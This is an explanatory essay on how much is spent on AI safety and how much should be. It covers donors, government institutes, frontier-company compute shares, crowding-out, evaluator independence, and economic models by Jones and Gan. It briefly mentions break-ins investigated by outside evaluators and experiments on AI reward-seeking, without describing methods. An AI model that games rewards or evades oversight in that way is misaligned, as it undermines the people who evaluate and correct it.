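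Coefficient Giving gave more than $1 billion in 2025 and expects its giving to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, according to BusinessDay. That would bring it to about $2.25 billion a year, but the total includes global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* gives a figure of $336 million for AI safety alone, taken from a 2023 estimate that covers several years of grants. The EA Crux Project, a wiki that compiles figures on donors, puts AI safety at about 12% of the foundation's giving. The foundation gave about $120 million to AI safety in 2025 if that share still held, or more than $330 million if it had risen to a third.

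According to the same wiki, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main channel for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's giving, distributed another $34 million in 2025. Most of his giving goes to AI safety. With smaller donors included, a fair guess for total spending in 2025 is between $150 million and $400 million.

Much more money for AI safety may be coming. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values at about $130 billion. The foundation has not said how much of that stake it will spend on safety. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $113 billion when the company went public. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* notes that the pledge isn't binding and names no recipients or dates.

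Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would hold $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that the AI companies had not settled how such schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. The fund won't pay for lobbying, and it may pay for very little safety work. Olson reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company, and that one use it has suggested for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs.

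Anthropic's staff may also give a lot, and about half take part in a scheme that matches their donations. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that the company's value could collapse, or that employees could spend the money on luxuries such as yachts instead.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of $300 billion over several years. Both figures cover giving to all causes. If only 2% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, at least twice what donors gave the field in 2025.

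### What governments and companies spend

The British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became AISI. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, companies and charities for grants to outside researchers. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. These figures are from different years, and the British ones mix an institute's running costs with outside grants, so their total would mean little. Still, governments appear to spend no more than donors do, and perhaps less.

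Companies probably spend the most on AI safety, but their spending is the worst documented. Anthropic has disclosed more than most. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers one week and leaves out salaries. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training does, so the share is a poor measure of total effort, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

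Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as cited by the economist Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If research used between half and three quarters of that, safety's 6% share of the research spending would be roughly $170 million to $250 million a quarter, or up to about $1 billion a year. One company's safety computing may cost more than donors gave in total to AI safety in 2025.

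For OpenAI, the best-known figure is still the 20% of computing power that it promised for safety in 2023 and reportedly never delivered. Publication counts are not a reliable substitute. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* objects that frontier companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Counting papers will therefore overstate safety's share of the work.

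AI development costs far more than safety work. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $61 million a day on computing and infrastructure. Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI called in after the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which would cover about 14 hours of that spending. All donations to AI safety in 2025 would cover between two and a half days and a week.

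That comparison is striking, but it doesn't show the marginal value of another grant.

### Does outside money replace company money?

Accelerationists who call safety funding redundant can point to a real effect that economists call crowding out. If a donor pays for research that a company would have done anyway, the company can spend its own money on something else. The donor has then subsidised the company's other work, possibly including its capabilities research.

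The opposite can happen too. Outside researchers may discover a fault that the company then has to fix, or publish something embarrassing enough to make it act. Let *D* be the size of a grant, *c* the share of it that companies offset by cutting their own safety spending, and *k* the extra spending that the research provokes per dollar. Total spending on safety rises by

*D* × (1 − *c* + *k*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a $10 million grant for safety research leads a company to drop $4 million of its own. Total safety spending then rises by only $6 million. If the results also persuade the company to spend $15 million on better monitoring, the total increase is $21 million. Nobody has measured the size of either effect for AI safety. Grants should displace the most company spending on work that improves a product, and the least on work that might embarrass the company.

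The Hugging Face investigation is an example of work that needed funding long before anyone knew how it would be used. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and was still funding it when OpenAI needed outside investigators. OpenAI could have hired a consulting firm, but a firm that hopes for more work from OpenAI has a reason to go easy on it, and few consultants had spent years studying how AI agents misbehave.

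Outside evaluators also check claims that a company would rather have people take on trust. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the company's tests. The survey may have been the best evidence available, but the public ought to know that the safety claim depends on it.

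Money can't buy everything an evaluator needs, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence. A larger grant would not have changed that, though a law on access might.

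The redundancy claim is plausible for research that customers would pay for and weak for outside evaluation. Supporting it for safety work in general would also require figures that the companies haven't published. Cunningham and colleagues list how AI companies divide their research budgets as one of the biggest unknowns in their field. Gan notes that the White House accord sets no minimum for computing power used on safety, and that Anthropic plans its computing power as a whole instead of accounting for each kind of work separately.

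### Are the donors independent?

Some of the largest safety donors also own part of Anthropic. Tallinn led an early investment round that valued the company at $550 million, according to the EA Crux Project. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also invested early. Longterm Wiki estimates his stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026, and reports that he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Both wikis rely on estimates, so the size of the stakes is uncertain.

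Such a donor would lose money if an evaluator's report stopped Anthropic from selling a model, and might gain if the report stopped OpenAI. Giving the shares to charity removes the private profit, but the donor still has a reason to want a high share price because it means more money for good causes. Redwood's work on the OpenAI break-in doesn't test this conflict of interest, because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor. METR's candour about Anthropic's redactions is more reassuring, but it doesn't show what an evaluator would do if a major donor objected.

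Stan raises a different problem, which is that outside scrutiny of AI now depends on the share prices of AI companies. If a serious accident made those prices crash, evaluators could lose their funding just when people most needed them. A donor can reduce this risk by selling shares early and giving evaluators several years of funding at once.

More donors would also help. Cari Tuna, Moskovitz's wife and partner in giving, said in an interview published by Stanford PACS that other people gave more than $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025. But if most of the new donors work at Anthropic or OpenAI, they will have the same conflict of interest. Government grants avoid that conflict, though officials may be reluctant to fund research that contradicts them.

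### Is money what the field lacks?

More money is useful only if someone can spend it well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* quotes an estimate that the new AI fortunes could support the equivalent of 100 copies of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that the money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. Charities of all kinds were already preparing to expand in November, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

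Suppose 1,000 people can do useful safety research outside AI companies, and each costs $300,000 a year. The field can then spend $300 million a year well. If donors double that to $600 million but only 100 more good researchers can be found, hiring them costs $30 million, and the other $270 million will raise salaries or pay for weaker projects. Over several years, more of the money funds good research, because higher pay and training programmes attract people from other fields.

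Computing power is another limit. No charity can match a frontier company's budget, so some experiments on the largest models will happen only inside the companies. Many other experiments are cheap, and AI agents can increasingly do parts of the work. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that computing power becomes less useful to AI research if people remain necessary for some steps, such as choosing which idea to pursue. The same could easily be true of safety research.

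A critic of safety funding can therefore argue that donors should increase their giving slowly. This is a good argument for spending the new billions gradually, but a poor one for cutting the grants that existing researchers depend on.

### How much would selfish people pay?

During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. His earlier model dealt with whether to accept AI's risk at all. Here he assumes that AI is coming and asks how much Americans should spend on safety, even if they care only about their own lives.

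In the model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. AI might kill everyone once, at the end of a dangerous period of *T* years. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + [1 − δ(*x*)] × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption, *V* is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The chance of extinction is

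δ(*x*) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × e^(−*ax*)].

Without any spending the risk is δ₀. Money can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and *a* measures how quickly. Jones sets *a* by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety. He calls that fraction ξ, so that *a* = −*T* × ln(1 − ξ). With income set to 1, the best share of GDP to spend each year, *s*, solves

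e^(*as*) = *a* × φ × δ₀ × *W* × (1 − *s*)².

*W* is the discounted value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Jones assumes a typical American has 40 years left and the danger arrives in ten, which leaves three quarters of the value. Discounting at 1% a year brings *W* to about 122.

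One of his cautious cases shows how the calculation works. The risk is 0.5%, half of it is removable, the dangerous period lasts ten years, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Then *a* is 10 × 0.693, or 6.93, and the equation becomes

e^(6.93*s*) = 2.11 × (1 − *s*)².

With no spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.11, so some spending is worthwhile. At 8.3% of GDP, both sides equal 1.78, so Jones's answer is to spend that share every year for ten years.

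That answer fails a simple cost-benefit check, because the country spends about six times what the reduction in risk is worth. Over the decade, it spends 83% of one year's GDP. This removes 0.11 percentage points of risk, which is worth 0.11% of 122 years' GDP, or about 13% of one year's GDP. Jones's other main cases fail the same check.

| Risk without spending | Jones's best spending per year | Total over ten years | Value of the risk removed |
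|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.83 years of GDP | 0.13 years of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 1.58 years of GDP | 0.41 years of GDP |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 2.32 years of GDP | 0.98 years of GDP |

Jones's March 2025 draft seems to have a units error. It counts ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. Including all ten years of cost divides the right-hand side of his equation by ten, and the best level of spending then drops to zero in all three cases. For the best level to return to 8.3%, the risk has to be 5% instead of 0.5%, and for it to return to 15.8%, the risk has to be 10%.

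A 5% risk isn't outlandish. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least that, though not for the next ten years in particular. But the correction undermines the claim that even a 1% risk justifies spending several percent of GDP. It also affects Jones's simulations, in which he drew the inputs at random ten million times. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converts Jones's lower figure of 1% of GDP to $290 billion a year for the United States and concludes that AI safety gets less than a thousandth of what it should. The corrected model doesn't support that conclusion unless the risk is much higher than 1%.

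### What does a dollar of safety buy?

The least certain input is ξ, the effect of spending a year's GDP on AI safety. No country has ever spent that much on a research problem, so Jones had no data for ξ and tried values from 0 to 0.99.

The shape of his curve matters as much. It is nearly straight at the start, so the first billion dollars achieves about as much as the thousandth billion. With a 1% risk and his other standard assumptions, $1 billion cuts the chance of extinction by about one in nine million. Real research budgets rarely work like that, because the first researchers try the most promising ideas, and a shortage of people limits what more money can do long before spending reaches trillions.

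Suppose instead that spending $10 billion a year for ten years removed a tenth of the removable risk. That figure is also invented, but it is less strange than asking about a year's GDP. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, the programme would cut it by 0.05 percentage points. At Jones's value of life, that would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans alone, over ten times the cost. The programme would take about 0.03% of American GDP each year, far below Jones's figures but several times the spending anyone can document today. Selfish people could therefore have good reason to spend much more than they do now, if the early money works reasonably well.

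### Who should give up computing power?

A frontier AI company has a limited number of chips, and chips used for safety research can't also be used to serve customers or make models more capable. Gan starts by asking whether, if a regulator wanted more safety research, the chips should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model follows one company for 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding until it outperforms top experts in general. At first, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers 45% and safety 5%. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*, which grows each month by

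σ × [½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)],

where *s* is now safety's share of computing power and σ is how much the company learns in a month at the original 5%. Half of the learning needs no dedicated chips, because the company also learns from models in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Tripling safety's share to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only about 37%.

The danger in each month is what it would be without any safety knowledge, multiplied by e^(−*S*). Knowledge gained early is especially valuable because it reduces the danger in every later month. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

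Gan starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe and lets the regulator take away up to 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the 18 months. Giving safety a steady share of about 15% of the computing power, taken from customers' services, lowers the chance to 58%. The chance falls further, to 51%, if safety gets more than a third of the computing power at first and drops back to 5% by the halfway point. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

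This version should appeal to accelerationists and meets their objection to delay, because capability researchers keep all their chips and no advance arrives late. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service. Accelerationists who object to regulators would still object to the plan.

Gan doesn't think the chips for safety research should always come from those serving customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays when the chips used for that research can start serving customers. In the standard version of Gan's model, it is better to take chips from customers. Taking them from capability research becomes better if that research uses more than about 64% of the computing power, since losing a few chips then delays it only a little. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half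 of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability research. But that 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the research share may be below 64%.

The starting risks are assumptions, as in Gan's model of competing companies. Gan set σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 98%, and a steady safety share of about 15% would lower it only to 97%. The model also assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which even Anthropic has done only for a single week, using rough labels. The model gives a good reason to do safety work early, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

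### The case for a smaller budget

The best argument for spending less is that the money could save lives elsewhere. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion would save about 200,000 people if those charities could use it all. To save as many people alive today in expectation, a $1 billion safety programme would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 40,000. That is about 200 times the reduction Jones's curve implies at a 1% risk. A donor who wants to save lives should therefore fund a safety project only if it looks far more effective per dollar than the average spending in Jones's enormous budget. Some projects may meet that standard, but the size of the danger alone can't show that a particular one does.

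*Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* proposes spending a few million dollars on peer-reviewed academic research, and more only if evidence of danger accumulates. The post compares this to NEO Surveyor, a NASA telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids before anyone pays to deflect one. That order is sensible, but NASA expects the telescope to cost about $1.2 billion, so gathering evidence can be expensive too. By the post's own rule, the summer's break-ins and the reward-seeking experiments are a reason to spend more than a few million.

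Müller and Spielkamp, who write for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that fear of extinction draws money and attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and election misinformation. They also distrust calculations in which a tiny probability multiplied by countless future people outweighs everyone's present rights. That objection doesn't apply to a calculation like Jones's, which counts only people alive today. Their first objection is fair when the same funder has to choose between preventing extinction and reducing present harms. But it gives accelerationists little support, because AlgorithmWatch wants more oversight of AI companies.

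It is also odd that charities pay to check some of the richest companies in the world. But ending the donations wouldn't make the companies pay, and evaluators hired by the companies would lack the independence that makes outside evaluation useful. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill would raise about $220 million a year, within the range of what all donors gave in 2025, and Anthropic would have no say in which evaluators got the money.
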